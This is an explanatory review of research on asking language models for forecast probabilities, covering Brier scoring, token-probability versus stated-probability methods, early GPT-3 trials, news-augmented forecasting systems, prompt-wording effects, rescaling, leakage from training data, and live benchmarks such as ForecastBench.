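# Asking language models directly for forecast probabilities

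## How a probability is asked for, and the first trials with GPT-3

A forecast probability is the estimated chance of an event whose outcome nobody yet knows, such as a 35% chance of rain tomorrow. Forecasting platforms like Metaculus collect these estimates from large groups of people and combine them into a crowd forecast. Each question has a deadline and written rules for deciding the outcome. Large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, can also answer such questions with a percentage, within seconds and at very little cost. It is harder to tell how far to trust that percentage, and some of the earliest attempts to find out used GPT-3, a model that OpenAI released in 2020.

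Those early attempts used direct asking, which means one prompt to one model, with no search results, market price or combining of answers. Much of the later work gives the model news articles or a market price along with the question, or builds a forecasting system, a program that searches for news, makes several forecasts and combines them. A good score for such a system is weak evidence that direct asking works well, because the search or the combining may be the main reason for it.

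### Scoring a forecast

One forecast on its own settles little, since an event with a true 70% chance fails to happen three times in ten. Judges therefore score many forecasts together. The usual yardstick comes from weather forecasting. Brier (1950), in *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability*, proposed taking the gap between each forecast and its outcome, squaring it and averaging the results. For yes/no questions, the form in common use today is

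Brier score = (1/N) × Σ (f − o)²

where N is the number of forecasts, f is a forecast and o is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. A forecast of 70% costs 0.09 if the event happens and 0.49 if it doesn't. Lower is better, zero is perfect, and a forecaster who always says 50% scores exactly 0.25. (Brier's original version also counted the "no" side of each question, so it runs from 0 to 2 and gives double the modern figure.)

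Squaring the error gives forecasters a reason to report the probability they believe. If a forecaster believes that an event has probability p but announces f, the expected score is p(1 − f)² + (1 − p)f². This is smallest when f equals p, so overstating or understating confidence worsens the expected score.

A forecaster is well calibrated if events given a 70% chance happen about 70% of the time, and likewise for other probabilities. In a series of 85 rain forecasts that Brier tabulated, rain fell only half the time when the forecast was 80% or more, which is poor calibration. A good forecaster also needs discrimination, the ability to separate events that happen from those that do not. Someone who forecasts a 30% chance of rain every day, in a place where it rains three days in ten, is perfectly calibrated but does not distinguish rainy days from dry ones. The Brier score depends on both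 calibration and discrimination.

### Reading the forecast from the next token

*Straightforwardly eliciting probabilities from GPT-3*, a post by the forecaster Nuño Sempere from 9 February 2023, describes two ways to get a probability from the model.

The first method uses the probabilities that a language model computes, at each step, for every token that could come next. OpenAI's *Understanding and counting tokens* defines a token, the unit in which models process text, as anything from a single character to a whole word. A chat window shows only the token that the program picked, but a programmer can sometimes ask for the probabilities.

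Sempere took the question "At the end of 2023, will Vladimir Putin be President of Russia?" and added "[Yes/No]" at the end. The probabilities of the possible next tokens then give the forecast. Suppose, with invented figures, that GPT-3 assigns 0.30 to "Yes", 0.06 to "yes", 0.10 to "No" and 0.02 to "no". Adding the capitalised and lower-case forms, which can be different tokens, gives 0.36 for yes and 0.12 for no, or 0.48 in total. The forecast is 0.36/0.48, or 75%. The division discards the remaining 0.52, which went to tokens that don't answer the question, perhaps a line break. If that remainder is very large, the forecast rests on a small share of the total probability. One query is enough, because running the prompt a hundred times and counting the answers would only estimate the same ratio with added noise.

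A related idea is to compare the probabilities of two whole sentences, one saying that Putin will be president and one saying that he will not. If the first were nine times as probable as the second, the forecast would be 90%. Sempere pointed out that GPT-3's programming interface did not seem to offer sentence probabilities, and that the negative sentence has an extra word. The extra word lowers that sentence's probability, which is the product of the probabilities of its tokens. If every token had probability 0.5, a six-token sentence would have probability 1/64 and a seven-token sentence 1/128. The shorter sentence would be twice as probable, giving a forecast of 67% based only on sentence length.

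The probability of a sentence depends on its wording as well as its length, because it measures how likely someone is to write those words, and true statements can be phrased in unlikely ways. *If Probable, Then Acceptable?* (2025) compared sentence probabilities with the probabilities that four open models stated when asked about the same material, such as whether a woman who sunbathes on the beach will get sunburned. The correlations ran from 0.07 to 0.19, where 1 would be perfect agreement. Comparing the probabilities of "Yes" and "No" avoids most of these problems, since both are short answers in the same position, but a model may still favour one word for reasons unrelated to the question.

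The token-probability method also requires the company that runs the model to release token probabilities. In *GPT 5.2 LogProbs support removed?*, a 2026 thread on OpenAI's developer forum, a user quoted an error message from the interface, "logprobs are not supported with reasoning models." (Logprobs are the logarithms of token probabilities.) GPT-5.1 still returned some. Researchers with open models don't have this problem, and *Do Language Models Update their Forecasts with New Information?* (2025) used both methods, though its token measure averages over every token in the answer instead of comparing the probabilities of "Yes" and "No".

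### Asking for a number

The second method in Sempere's post is to ask the model directly: "Will Putin be the president of Russia in 2023? Probability in %:". The model completes the text by writing a probability.

This number is different from a token probability, though the two are easy to confuse. Damien Laird, who writes about forecasting global catastrophes, explained the distinction in a research summary of April 2023. Suppose a chatbot replies "90%" to a question about a Mars landing, and the model gave that reply a probability of 80% among all the replies it could have written. The forecast is still 90%, because the 80% is only the probability that the model would write that reply.

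GPT-3 did poorly when asked this way with no further help, according to Sempere, who then used a template. The template explains that good forecasts often start from a base rate, meaning how frequently something has happened in the past, and then adjust it slightly. Its one example is the chance of a schism in the Catholic Church in 2023. The Church has had around 40 schisms in 2,000 years, or 2% a year, and four in the last 100 years, or 4% a year. The example uses 3%, which is between the two rates, and raises it to 5% because the Church in Germany is in a dispute with Rome. The new question follows, and the model continues the pattern, writing out some reasoning before it gives a figure.

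The 2% and the 4% come from counting, but the choice of 3% and the two points for Germany are judgements, and the template has no rule for making them. Sempere found that the approach "does somewhat better" but gave no scores. The post also gives two cases where base rates mislead. One is global nuclear war, which has no track record to count. The other is virtual-reality headsets, which had long failed to reach the mainstream but had been getting cheaper and better, so a forecast based only on past adoption could easily be too low.

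Researchers have not settled which of the two methods gives better numbers, partly because the result depends on how they measure it. Kim and Kang (2026), in *Same Answer, Different Confidence*, ran five open models on four sets of quiz questions, kept each model's answer fixed, and read the token probability of that answer after different lead-in texts. The average was 0.149 after the bare question and 0.732 after the prompt that had originally asked for a guess and a probability. In 8 of the 20 combinations of model and question set, this change alone reversed which method looked better calibrated. These were trivia answers, not forecasts, so the effect may not be the same size for forecasts. But every token probability is conditional on the text before it, including the probability of a "Yes" about Putin.

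### The 2022 trial on Metaculus questions

Kirk Bonde (2022) had published scores from a separate trial nine months earlier, in May 2022. The post, *Getting GPT-3 to predict Metaculus questions*, describes downloading every yes/no question on Metaculus, keeping those with an unambiguous outcome, and asking the most powerful version of GPT-3 to state a probability for each.

The prompt began by describing a "very knowledgable and epistemically modest analyst" giving likelihoods to events. Three examples followed: the cost of sequencing a human genome falling below $500 by mid-2016 (43%), Russia invading Ukrainian territory in 2022 (64%) and the United States rejoining the Iran nuclear deal before 2023 (55%). The question came next, without its full description. Kirk Bonde tried many variations and judged them mainly by how often GPT-3 returned a readable number, rather than by how accurate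 the numbers were. The best prompt produced usable answers to 770 of 786 questions (the post also gives the total as 788).

GPT-3 scored 0.33. The Metaculus crowd scored 0.19.

A forecaster who picks a number f between 0 and 1 uniformly at random would also be expected to score about 0.33. If the event happens, the expected score is the integral of (1 − f)² from 0 to 1, which is 1/3. If it does not happen, the expected score is the integral of f² over the same range, which is also 1/3. So GPT-3 matched random guessing, as Kirk Bonde noted, and would have done better by answering 50% every time, which scores 0.25. Over 770 questions, luck is unlikely to explain a gap of that size.

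The score doesn't prove that GPT-3 was guessing, however. A forecaster who only ever says 95% or 5%, and leans the right way on 64% of questions, does have some ability to tell likely events from unlikely ones, but would also score about 0.33 because the scoring penalizes confident mistakes heavily. Kirk Bonde similarly suggested that GPT-3 might have the relevant common sense but fail to turn it into percentages, either because of an inherent limit or because the prompt was confusing. The post proposed having the model answer "Likely", "Uncertain" or "Unlikely" and reading these as 75%, 50% and 25%. If the hypothetical forecaster said 75% and 25% instead of 95% and 5%, the score would fall to about 0.24, slightly better than always saying 50%. Kirk Bonde did not run the test, which would have taken another hour and $20. The average score isn't enough to determine whether GPT-3 was guessing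 or failing to express what it knew. A table of stated probabilities against outcomes, like Brier's for rain, would help, and Kirk Bonde put the raw predictions online.

Both GPT-3 and the crowd had advantages in this comparison. Zou, Xiao and colleagues (2022) pointed out in *Forecasting Future World Events with Neural Networks* that many of the questions had resolved before OpenAI trained GPT-3, so some answers would have been in the training data. That should have helped GPT-3, which makes its 0.33 look even worse. But the crowd could read the news and the full question, and GPT-3 could do neither. Laird, who called the trial an informal test, added that the prompt asked only for a percentage and left no room for step-by-step reasoning. The trial shows that this prompt, with this model, gave forecasts that nobody should have used, but not how much of the failure was due to GPT-3 and how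 much to the prompt.

Readers of the post suggested ways to find out. One proposed extracting the probabilities of "Yes" and "No" and normalising them, the token-probability method that Sempere described the following February. Others wanted to try fine-tuning, which is further training on examples of the task. One existing candidate was a version of GPT-3 that Lin, Hilton and Evans had trained to state its confidence in its own answers, described in *Teaching models to express their uncertainty in words* (2022). Its stated confidence was well calibrated, but according to Laird, that work involved simple arithmetic problems, which are very different from geopolitical questions.

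A later commenter tried GPT-4, the successor model, on 20 questions and reported that it did about as well as the crowd. For a fair comparison, the commenter used crowd forecasts from January 2022, close to the end of GPT-4's training data in September 2021. Twenty questions is a very small sample, and a single event that happens after a 10% forecast adds 0.04 to the average score, nearly a third of the gap between GPT-3 and the crowd.

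### Sempere's proposals and verdict

Sempere's post ends with suggestions for a more determined effort. The base-rate template could become one of several, with the model choosing whichever suits the question. One alternative would use Laplace's rule of succession, which estimates the chance of an event that has occurred s times in n opportunities as (s + 1)/(n + 2). An event that has not happened in eight years would then get a 10% chance for the next year instead of zero. Another template would ask how plausible a well-informed member of the public finds the event, and a third would split the event into the steps that must occur and estimate the probability of each.

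Another proposal was to have one copy of GPT break a problem into parts, hand them to other copies and assemble the results. Sempere doubted that GPT's reasoning was good enough to hold up when passed between copies. Searching the internet for Wikipedia pages or news articles looked like "an easy win". The last proposal was to collect 100 to 1,000 worked forecasts from good forecasters and fine-tune a model on them. *Approaching Human-Level Forecasting with Language Models* (2024) later tested both search and fine-tuning.

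Sempere pursued none of this because the probabilities seemed "quite mediocre as of 2023-02-06". The post places GPT-3 on the early, flat part of a curve, where tweaks bring little reward, but adds that having them ready might help someone notice sooner when the curve steepens. The supporting evidence is a shared document that applies both methods to material from the blog Slate Star Codex, and the post gives no score. The verdict is therefore a practised forecaster's impression of one model in one month, which is a poor basis for conclusions about language models in general, though a reasonable one for dropping a side project.

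The post also appeared on the Effective Altruism Forum, where a commenter suggested that such a verdict could quickly become outdated. The commenter had given roughly the same prompt to a model from Anthropic and found its probabilities much closer than GPT-3's to the prices on Manifold, a prediction market. The commenter gave no figures, and being closer to market prices does not necessarily mean being more accurate, since the market can be wrong. Adding ten web search results to the prompt brought the forecasts closer still, but by less than changing the model had. The commenter thought this was mainly because the search results were unhelpful.

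## Tests on settled questions: wording, calibration and leakage

Scoring live forecasts means waiting months for outcomes, so researchers usually test models on settled questions, whose answers are already known. They choose events from after the model's knowledge cutoff, the date after which its training data holds little or nothing, so that the model has to forecast rather than remember. Newer models with later cutoffs leave fewer settled questions to use, and a fair comparison of several models needs events from after the latest cutoff. On Autocast, an early benchmark from 2022, the best model that Zou and colleagues tested got 65.4% of questions right, compared with 92.8% for the human crowd.

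### Adding news, fine-tuning and averaging

For *Approaching Human-Level Forecasting with Language Models*, Danny Halawi and three colleagues at UC Berkeley collected 48,754 questions from five forecasting platforms. They kept the yes/no questions and dropped those that were vague, personal or of little interest to forecasters, which left 5,516. The test set was the 914 questions that opened on or after 1 June 2023, after the models' training cutoffs. They used the rest, which had all resolved before that date, for training and tuning.

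The team simulated forecasts on up to five dates per question, bunched towards the start. For a question scheduled to stay open for 70 days, about the average, the dates fall around days 2, 5, 13, 30 and 69. The team based these dates on the scheduled closing date, even if the question resolved sooner. A question about whether a rocket will lift off by 1 May can resolve early only if the rocket lifts off, so basing the dates on when the question actually resolved would have revealed the answer.

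The team first tested 14 models without giving them any news. Most scored around 0.25 or worse, no better than always answering 50%. The best, a version of GPT-4 from November 2023, scored 0.208, while the crowd scored 0.149. Asking GPT-4 to reason in writing first made almost no difference (0.209), and it made one of the smaller models, Llama-2-13B, much worse (0.268 instead of 0.226).

The team then built a forecasting system. A language model turns the question into search queries, including some about sub-questions. For an election, these might cover campaign finances and the economy as well as polls. GPT-3.5 discards irrelevant articles and summarises the rest, and the 15 most relevant summaries go into the forecasting prompt. That prompt asks the model to restate the question, argue both sides, weigh the arguments, compare its answer with base rates, and check for overconfidence.

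For fine-tuning, the team generated 73,632 reasoned forecasts on the training questions and kept 13,253 that beat the crowd. A very overconfident forecast can beat the crowd by luck, so they discarded any that differed from the crowd's by more than 15 percentage points. They fine-tuned GPT-4 on 6,000 of the remaining examples. The finished system averages three forecasts from this model and three from ordinary GPT-4, using a method that limits the influence of outliers.

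| Forecaster | Brier score on the test set |
|---|---|
| Best single model, no news | 0.208 |
| System without news or fine-tuning | 0.206 |
| System with news, without fine-tuning | 0.186 |
| Full system | 0.179 |
| Crowd | 0.149 |
| Full system averaged with the crowd | 0.146 |

News accounts for 0.020 of the 0.029 improvement over the best single model, and fine-tuning for 0.007. The elaborate prompt helped very little without news. In the last row of the table, the crowd's forecast has four times the weight of the system's.

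The system beat the crowd on some questions. The team had used the earlier questions to identify three favourable conditions: the crowd's forecast was between 30% and 70%, the question had opened fairly recently, and the search had found at least five relevant articles. On the 22% of test forecasts that met all three, the system scored 0.240 and the crowd 0.247. Both did only slightly better than a constant forecast of 50%, which would score 0.25. The gap between them was a little over 1.5 standard errors, and the team warned that its standard errors were probably too small. Applying the first condition also requires a crowd forecast.

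The system did worse than the crowd on questions where the crowd was confident, largely because it rarely gave very low probabilities. Halawi's team suspected that safety training, which makes chatbots more cautious, also teaches them to hedge their forecasts. They did not test this by comparing the models with versions from before that training.

### Calibration and discrimination

Hedging is a calibration problem. But a forecaster who gives the same chance of rain every day can be perfectly calibrated with no discrimination at all, and can still get a good score. If 20% of the events in a set happen, saying 20% every time scores 0.2 × 0.8² + 0.8 × 0.2² = 0.16, much better than 0.25. A standard formula, the Murphy decomposition, separates the parts of the score:

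Brier score = calibration error − discrimination + r(1 − r)

Here r is the overall share of events that happened. The formula groups forecasts with the same stated probability. Calibration error is the average squared gap between a group's forecast and the share of its events that happened. Discrimination is the average squared gap between that share and r. The last term depends only on the questions. For the forecaster who always says 20%, the sum is 0 − 0 + 0.16.

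Most questions on forecasting platforms resolve "no", so a model that habitually gives low probabilities can score well. This probably happened when *Can Language Models Use Forecasting Strategies?* (Pratt, Blumberg and colleagues, 2024) tested PaLM 2, a Google model whose training data ended in July 2022, on 78 events from a market in which Google employees trade play money. All the forecasts were dated 1 August 2022, so the model and the traders had similar information. With a basic prompt, PaLM 2 scored 0.1221, better than the market's 0.1334. Prompting it to use techniques that help human forecasters worsened its score, to 0.1562 for starting from base rates and 0.1895 for breaking the event into steps.

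Pratt and colleagues suspected that PaLM 2 was benefiting from a bias towards low numbers. When they separately scored the events that happened and those that didn't, then averaged the two results, the market scored better than PaLM 2 (0.1746 against 0.1955). They also reworded each event as its opposite. The probabilities of an event and its opposite should add up to 100%, but PaLM 2's added up to about 86% on average. When they used the reworded questions and subtracted each answer from 100%, the average forecast rose from 25% to 40% and the overall score worsened to 0.1814.

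The rewording test is the more convincing of the two, because giving equal weight to the two outcomes penalises low forecasts even when they are correct. In the earlier example, always saying 20% would score 0.34 instead of 0.16. The bias can't fully explain PaLM 2's score. The published scores imply that about a quarter of the 78 events happened, so saying 25% every time would have scored about 0.19. PaLM 2 did much better than that, so it had some ability to pick out the likelier events. But its lead over the market disappeared when the same questions were phrased the other way round.

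### Token probabilities and stated probabilities

Studies of quiz questions and arithmetic offer limited guidance on whether token probabilities make better forecasts than stated ones. *Leveraging Log Probabilities in Language Models to Forecast Future Events* (Soru and Marshall, 2025) combines the two methods to forecast real events. GPT-4o states a probability, and a program averages that number with the others the model might have written, weighting each by its token probability.

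Suppose the model gives "30%" a token probability of 0.6, "40%" a probability of 0.3 and "20%" a probability of 0.1. The forecast is then 0.6 × 30 + 0.3 × 40 + 0.1 × 20, or 32%. The spread of the candidates, here a standard deviation of six points, is used to measure the model's uncertainty. Sempere's token-probability method instead compares "Yes" with "No", without asking the model for a number.

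The program scored 0.186, and GPT-4o alone scored 0.236. But the program also had news and data on trends, and it adjusted its answers with a formula fitted to half of the events. Any of these could have produced the improvement, so the result is only weak evidence for token probabilities, though it is good evidence for the program as a whole. The test also covered only 72 events, all devised by a language model.

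### How much the wording matters

In *Prompt Engineering Large Language Models' Forecasting Capabilities*, Schoenegger, Jones and colleagues (2025) compared a plain request for a percentage with 37 variations, using 100 questions and four models. Only two variations made a statistically significant difference, and both made the forecasts worse. Telling the model to use Bayesian reasoning, which means starting from a probability and updating it with each piece of evidence, worsened the Brier score by 0.030. The "Propose-Evaluate-Select" prompt worsened it by 0.033.

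A prompt based on Sempere's idea of starting from a base rate improved the score slightly, by 0.011, and one about historical frequencies improved it by 0.014, but with 37 variations, some gains of that size could easily be luck. The plain prompt produced cautious forecasts, on average 13 points away from 50%. Asking for Bayesian reasoning increased that distance to 20 points, making the forecasts more confident but less accurate. Asking for step-by-step reasoning increased it to 17 points without making the forecasts worse.

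Metaculus published a more automated search for prompts in June 2025. Its program started with the prompt from Metaculus's own forecasting bots and had another model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, write 25 alternatives. The program tried these on 112 questions, altered and combined the best five, and repeated the process until it had tested 100 prompts. Metaculus then tested the best prompts on 230 new questions. All the prompts included recent news, so this did not test direct asking.

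The questions were still open, so Metaculus scored each forecast as if the crowd's probability were the true one. Higher scores are better, always saying 50% scores 0, and a perfect copy of the crowd would have scored 38.8. The best new prompt raised the score of GPT-4.1-nano, a small model, from −6.4 to 11.7. GPT-4.1's score rose from 15.0 to 21.5, but this gain is less certain because the error ranges overlap. DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model, did not improve, scoring 20.3 with the original prompt and 18.1 with the better of the two new ones.

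Even the gain for GPT-4.1 did not hold up in a live tournament in autumn 2025, where the optimised prompt averaged 2.76 points per question over about 350 questions and the original averaged 4.71. Metaculus suggested several possible reasons, including that some of the crowd forecasts used to select the prompt were out of date.

A more drastic change of wording can make forecasts much worse. Lu (2025), in *Evaluating LLMs on Real-World Forecasting Against Expert Forecasters*, gave models the same news with two prompts, one requesting a forecast and the other a script, set on the day the question resolved, in which the forecasting experts Nate Silver and Philip Tetlock discuss what happened. The script idea came from earlier work in which GPT-4 predicted winners at the 2022 Academy Awards well when asked for a story about a family watching the ceremony.

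In Lu's test, framing the questions as fiction mostly made forecasts worse. The score of OpenAI's o3 worsened from 0.135 to 0.199 and GPT-4.1's from 0.154 to 0.184, although one Qwen model improved slightly. The script prompt said that the experts were never wrong, because without that instruction some scripts showed them sighing over a missed forecast. The instruction may have encouraged overconfident probabilities.

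### Rescaling the answers

If a model hedges consistently, a formula can correct its forecasts afterwards. The usual choice is Platt scaling, which converts a probability into odds, raises the odds to a power and multiplies them by a constant. With a power of 1.5 and no constant, a forecast of 80%, or odds of 4 to 1, becomes odds of 8 to 1, or 89%, because 4 to the power 1.5 is 8. A forecast of 20% becomes 11%, and 50% stays the same. A power below 1 moves forecasts towards 50%, which helps when a model is overconfident.

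Rescaling can make forecasts worse. Moving an 80% forecast to 89% improves the expected Brier score by about 0.008 if such events happen 89% of the time, but worsens it by the same amount if they happen 80% of the time. The power and the constant therefore have to come from the model's record on earlier questions. Rescaling also doesn't help a model judge which of two events is more likely, because any positive power leaves the forecasts in the same order.

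In a May 2026 review, Metaculus reported that rescaling bots' forecasts from the first half of 2025 had improved their Brier scores on yes/no questions by 0.016. That is more than twice the improvement from fine-tuning the Berkeley system. But Halawi's team found that standard recalibration methods did not improve their system, which was already well calibrated.

### Leakage

The best-known claim that a model could forecast as well as the crowd depended partly on rescaling. *Superhuman Automated Forecasting* (Phan, Zeng and colleagues, September 2024) presented FiveThirtyNine, a system that had GPT-4o search for news, weigh the arguments and give a probability. On 177 Metaculus questions, its accuracy was 87.7% (±1.4 points), compared with 87.0% for the crowd. According to the Metaculus review, the system's Brier score was 0.0999 before rescaling and 0.0934 after it, while the crowd scored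 0.0952. The system was therefore ahead on Brier score only after rescaling, which was not applied to the crowd's forecasts.

A bigger problem was leakage, in which information about the outcome reaches the model forecasting it. Halawi ran the same code on 324 questions that all opened after November 2023. The system scored 0.195 and the crowd 0.141, according to comments on *ai forecasting bots incoming*, the system's announcement on the forum LessWrong. The new questions were harder for the crowd too, but the system's deficit grew from 0.005, before rescaling, to 0.054. One commenter wanted someone else to repeat the check before trusting it.

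Halawi identified one probable leak. Phan's team had assumed that GPT-4o's training data ended in October 2023, but the model could identify Mike Johnson as Kevin McCarthy's replacement as Speaker of the US House of Representatives, a change that happened at the end of that month. A Metaculus question covered this event.

The news search was another possible source of leakage. Phan and colleagues had limited it to articles published before a certain date, and one of their example questions was whether Israel would attack Iran before May 2024. A LessWrong reader searched for that topic with a cutoff of October 2023. The first result was dated August 2022 but included updates from April 2024. The reader later found that the code did try to check when articles were last modified, though those dates are often unreliable.

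Searching for old articles can leak the outcome of a settled question even if the articles are perfect copies of the originals. For example, if the question is whether Israel will attack and it then does, articles that predicted the attack attract more readers and rise in the search results, so a model that reads the top results gets a hint of the outcome.

Leakage can't affect a check of whether forecasts are consistent with each other, because the check doesn't use outcomes. Another reader asked FiveThirtyNine for the probability that Iran would acquire a nuclear weapon and got 35% for "before 2030" but 30% for "before 2040". The second period includes the first, so its probability cannot be lower.

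Telling a model to ignore what it has learned about events from before its cutoff only partly removes its advantage on them, which limits their use as extra test questions. *Simulated Ignorance Fails* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested this method with nine models and 477 Metaculus questions. Without instructions, the models did far better on events from before their cutoffs. Telling them to use only knowledge from before January 2023 closed 48% of the gap. The instruction closed 91% of the gap for business questions but only 33% for politics and geopolitics, perhaps because training data covers those events so heavily.

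Metaculus users found the older questions about as hard as the newer ones, scoring 0.232 and 0.243 respectively, so a difference in difficulty probably doesn't explain the gap in the models' scores. The models' scores also got sharply worse at their own training cutoffs. On questions from the last quarter of 2024, DeepSeek-V3.2, whose training data covered most or all of that period, scored 0.136, while GPT-5.1, with a cutoff in September 2024, scored 0.204. Their scores were much closer on events too recent to be in either model's training data.

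A model's written reasoning does not reliably reveal leakage. Some leaks are obvious, as when Gemini 2.5 Flash was asked whether any country would join NATO in 2023, listed parliamentary votes it was supposed to ignore, and answered 100%. But over 98% of the explanations contained no such slip, and the reasoning models had larger gaps than the others even though their explanations were slightly cleaner.

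In *Can LLMs Predict the Future?* (September 2026), Li, Li and Cong asked models directly for probabilities on 3,000 settled questions from the prediction market Polymarket, showing them only the question, and split the results by date. On the newer half, four Claude models scored between 0.183 and 0.192. Newer Claude versions were no better than older ones. Giving every question the same probability, equal to the share of events that happened, would have scored 0.216, although nobody could have known that share in advance. Of two older open models from the Qwen family, the larger scored 0.210 and the smaller 0.234.

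Unlike the models in the simulated-ignorance study, the Claude models scored slightly worse on the older events, which they could have remembered. Memory may still have helped Claude Opus. In the Murphy decomposition, its discrimination was higher on the older events (0.048 against 0.034), as it would be if the model remembered some of the answers. Its calibration was worse on those events, and their outcomes were more evenly balanced, which makes a low Brier score harder to get. The error ranges for discrimination overlap, so that difference could also be chance.

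The split also does not rule out leakage. The newer half begins on 30 June 2025, but the study lists later training cutoffs for three of the four Claude models, including January 2026 for Sonnet 4.6. Only Opus 4.1, with a cutoff of March 2025, could not have seen any of the outcomes in training, and it had the best score of the six, 0.183.

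## Live tournaments, from GPT-4 in 2023 to the systems of 2026

In a live test, a model makes its forecast before anyone knows the outcome. This removes most leakage, because the outcome can't be in the model's training data or in an old article that somebody has since updated. A little leakage can remain if an event is effectively decided while its question is still open, since a model with search may find the answer, though its human competitors can find it too.

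Live tests are often small, however, and the contestants get very different amounts of help.

### GPT-4 and the crowd of twelve models

For *Large Language Model Prediction Capabilities*, Schoenegger and Park (2023) entered GPT-4 in a Metaculus tournament that ran from July to October 2023 and had 843 participants. The questions included whether India's Chandrayaan-3 mission would land a rover on the Moon and whether the United Auto Workers would call a strike against any of the "Big Three" Detroit carmakers before 19 September.

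Schoenegger and Park gave GPT-4 no search tool, but they gave it the background and rules that Metaculus published with each question and, for some questions, the crowd's median forecast. They prompted it to act as a superforecaster (someone with a top record in forecasting tournaments) and to consider base rates and arguments on both sides. GPT-4 forecast each question once, and they compared that forecast with the crowd's median at the end of the same day, so the crowd could not benefit from later news.

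On the 23 yes/no questions, GPT-4 scored 0.20 and the crowd scored 0.07. GPT-4 was on the right side of 50% for 16 questions and the crowd for 22. GPT-4's score was not significantly different from 0.25, the score for always saying 50%, but that doesn't show that its forecasts were worthless. Its squared errors had a standard deviation of 0.18, so the standard error of its score was 0.18/√23, or about 0.04, and 0.20 is only a little more than one standard error better than 0.25. The gap between GPT-4 and the crowd was much larger and was significant (p = 0.003).

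Schoenegger, Park and two colleagues got a better result with more models in *Wisdom of the Silicon Crowd* (2024). They asked twelve models for forecasts on 31 yes/no questions from another three-month tournament, which had 925 human forecasters, and took the median of the models' answers. The median was more accurate than forecasting 50% on every question, and its accuracy did not differ significantly from the human crowd's.

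That is weak evidence that the two were equally good. Suppose the difference between their squared errors has a standard deviation of 0.2 across questions, an invented figure close to the one for GPT-4. The standard error over 31 questions is then 0.036, so a test would usually miss a true gap of 0.03, the gap between Halawi's full system and the crowd. Detecting a gap that size four times out of five would take about 350 questions.

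Critics had also flagged the study's method for letting later information reach the models, according to *AI forecasting in 2026* (2026), the Metaculus review from May. A live tournament doesn't prevent this leakage if the researchers ask some of the models a question after news has begun to settle it.

In a second experiment, the team showed GPT-4 and Claude 2 the human median and let them revise their forecasts. Their accuracy improved by 17% to 28%. But averaging each model's original forecast with the human median worked better still, so the models were not making the best use of the median.

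### ForecastBench

The Forecasting Research Institute runs a larger live test called ForecastBench, which publishes 500 new yes/no questions every two weeks. Half are "dataset" questions, which a program generates from sources such as stock prices, economic statistics and records of armed conflict. One example is whether the swimmer Summer McIntosh would still hold a certain world record a month later. The other half are "market" questions, such as whether a person will set foot on Mars by 2030, and are taken from prediction markets and forecasting platforms.

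Forecasters join at different times and answer different questions, so the institute adjusts their Brier scores for question difficulty. It also keeps two leaderboards. The baseline leaderboard is for models without tools or market prices, which is close to direct asking, although the prompts for dataset questions include the current value of the quantity being forecast. The tournament leaderboard allows any kind of help, and its prompts include the market price from about ten days before the forecasts are due.

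Bastani, Kučinskas and Karger reported in *How well can large language models predict the future?* that GPT-4.5 was the best model on the tournament leaderboard in October 2025, with a score of 0.101 (lower is better). Superforecasters scored 0.081, and GPT-4 had scored 0.131. The median forecast from members of the public had fallen from second place to 22nd in a year. The three researchers extended the trend in a straight line and projected that models would match superforecasters in November 2026, with a 95% range from December 2025 to January 2028.

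GPT-4.5 saw market prices but no news, and it mostly copied the prices. Its forecasts on market questions correlated at 0.994 with the prices in the prompt. It gave exactly the market price on 26 of 122 questions, and its median distance from the price was half a percentage point. Copying an accurate market produces a good score but shows very little about the model's own ability. The comparison with superforecasters was also indirect, because they and GPT-4.5 had no questions in common. The superforecasters answered theirs in July 2024, before GPT-4.5 existed, so the comparison relied on other models that had answered questions from both periods.

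### The claim of parity

By July 2026 the gap had narrowed further. The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that several entries were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters. The leading system, from the company Cassi AI, breaks a question into sub-questions, searches for recent information, collects forecasts from several models, and has another model review their reasoning and give the final probability. It was the first AI system from a named team to rank above the superforecasters on market questions.

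The result comes from full forecasting systems, not from asking a model directly. The institute tested the assumption that Cassi's system and the superforecasters were equally accurate and got a p-value of 0.41, so a difference like the observed one could easily arise by chance. The p-values for entries from xAI and Google DeepMind were between 0.14 and 0.16. None of these is low enough to rule out equal accuracy, but a high p-value doesn't prove it, as with the 31 questions in 2024. The institute wrote that its results fit parity better than a lead for AI.

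Good Judgment, a company that sells superforecasters' services, objected a week later in *Not So Fast*. It pointed out that AI systems keep improving, whereas the human scores all came from one round in July 2024. The superforecasters had also worked largely alone and hardly updated their forecasts, although discussion and updating are central to how they normally work. The company also criticized the questions. For example, "Will July 2026 be the warmest July on record?" counts as a market question, but climate records provide much of the answer.

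Good Judgment has a commercial interest in the answer, but the institute had already conceded the main point. It had acknowledged that it last collected superforecasters' predictions in 2024 and that the statistical link to them "grows less reliable over time". The two sides mostly disagree about how much a comparison with a baseline that old is worth.

The company's other evidence is weaker. It cited a *Financial Times* test in which an AI system only matched the market on US interest-rate decisions and relied heavily on market prices. It also said that superforecasters gave a September 2025 rate cut a 100% chance when the market's estimate was in the low 90s. The cut happened, but a forecast of 100% beats one of 92% by only 0.0064 on the Brier score.

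The institute promised a new superforecaster round for fall 2026 to replace the old baseline, but it does not appear to have published any results by early December. On 19 November, Alexander (2026) wrote in *The AI Forecasting Agenda* that AI forecasters "now equal or beat top human performance" on traditional questions. The ForecastBench evidence at that time was still the July post.

### What a market price is worth

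*The Copier Line* (Dominus, August 2026) used 423,396 forecasts from the tournament to measure how far the market price accounts for scores on market questions. Dominus, who writes under a pseudonym, published the code.

ForecastBench now reports a Brier Index, on which higher is better. As Epoch AI explains, 100 is perfect and 50 corresponds to an uninformed guess. For market questions the formula is

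Brier Index = 100 × (1 − √(F − M + C))

where F is the forecaster's Brier score, M is the market's score on the same questions, and C is the market's average score over all the questions, which was 0.0769 in August. A forecaster who matched the market price on the day forecasts were due would have F equal to M and get about 72.3. The price in the prompt is ten days older and slightly less accurate, so copying it gives 70.93.

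ForecastBench has run its own models on the same questions with and without that price, so it is easy to measure how much the price helps.

| Forecaster on market questions | Help | Brier Index |
|---|---|---|
| Always 50% | None | 50 |
| ForecastBench's own models | No market price | 51.5 |
| ForecastBench's own models | Market price in the prompt | 68.1 |
| Exact copy of the price in the prompt | Market price | 70.93 |
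| Superforecasters, July 2024 | Market price | 75.6 |
| Cassi AI's system | Full forecasting system | 76.6 |

Without the market price, the models scored barely better than a constant forecast of 50%. Seeing the price improved their scores on the same questions by a median of 15.66 points, but they would have scored even better by simply repeating it. The superforecasters also saw the price, and one wrote, "I think the current market price of 36% is about right."

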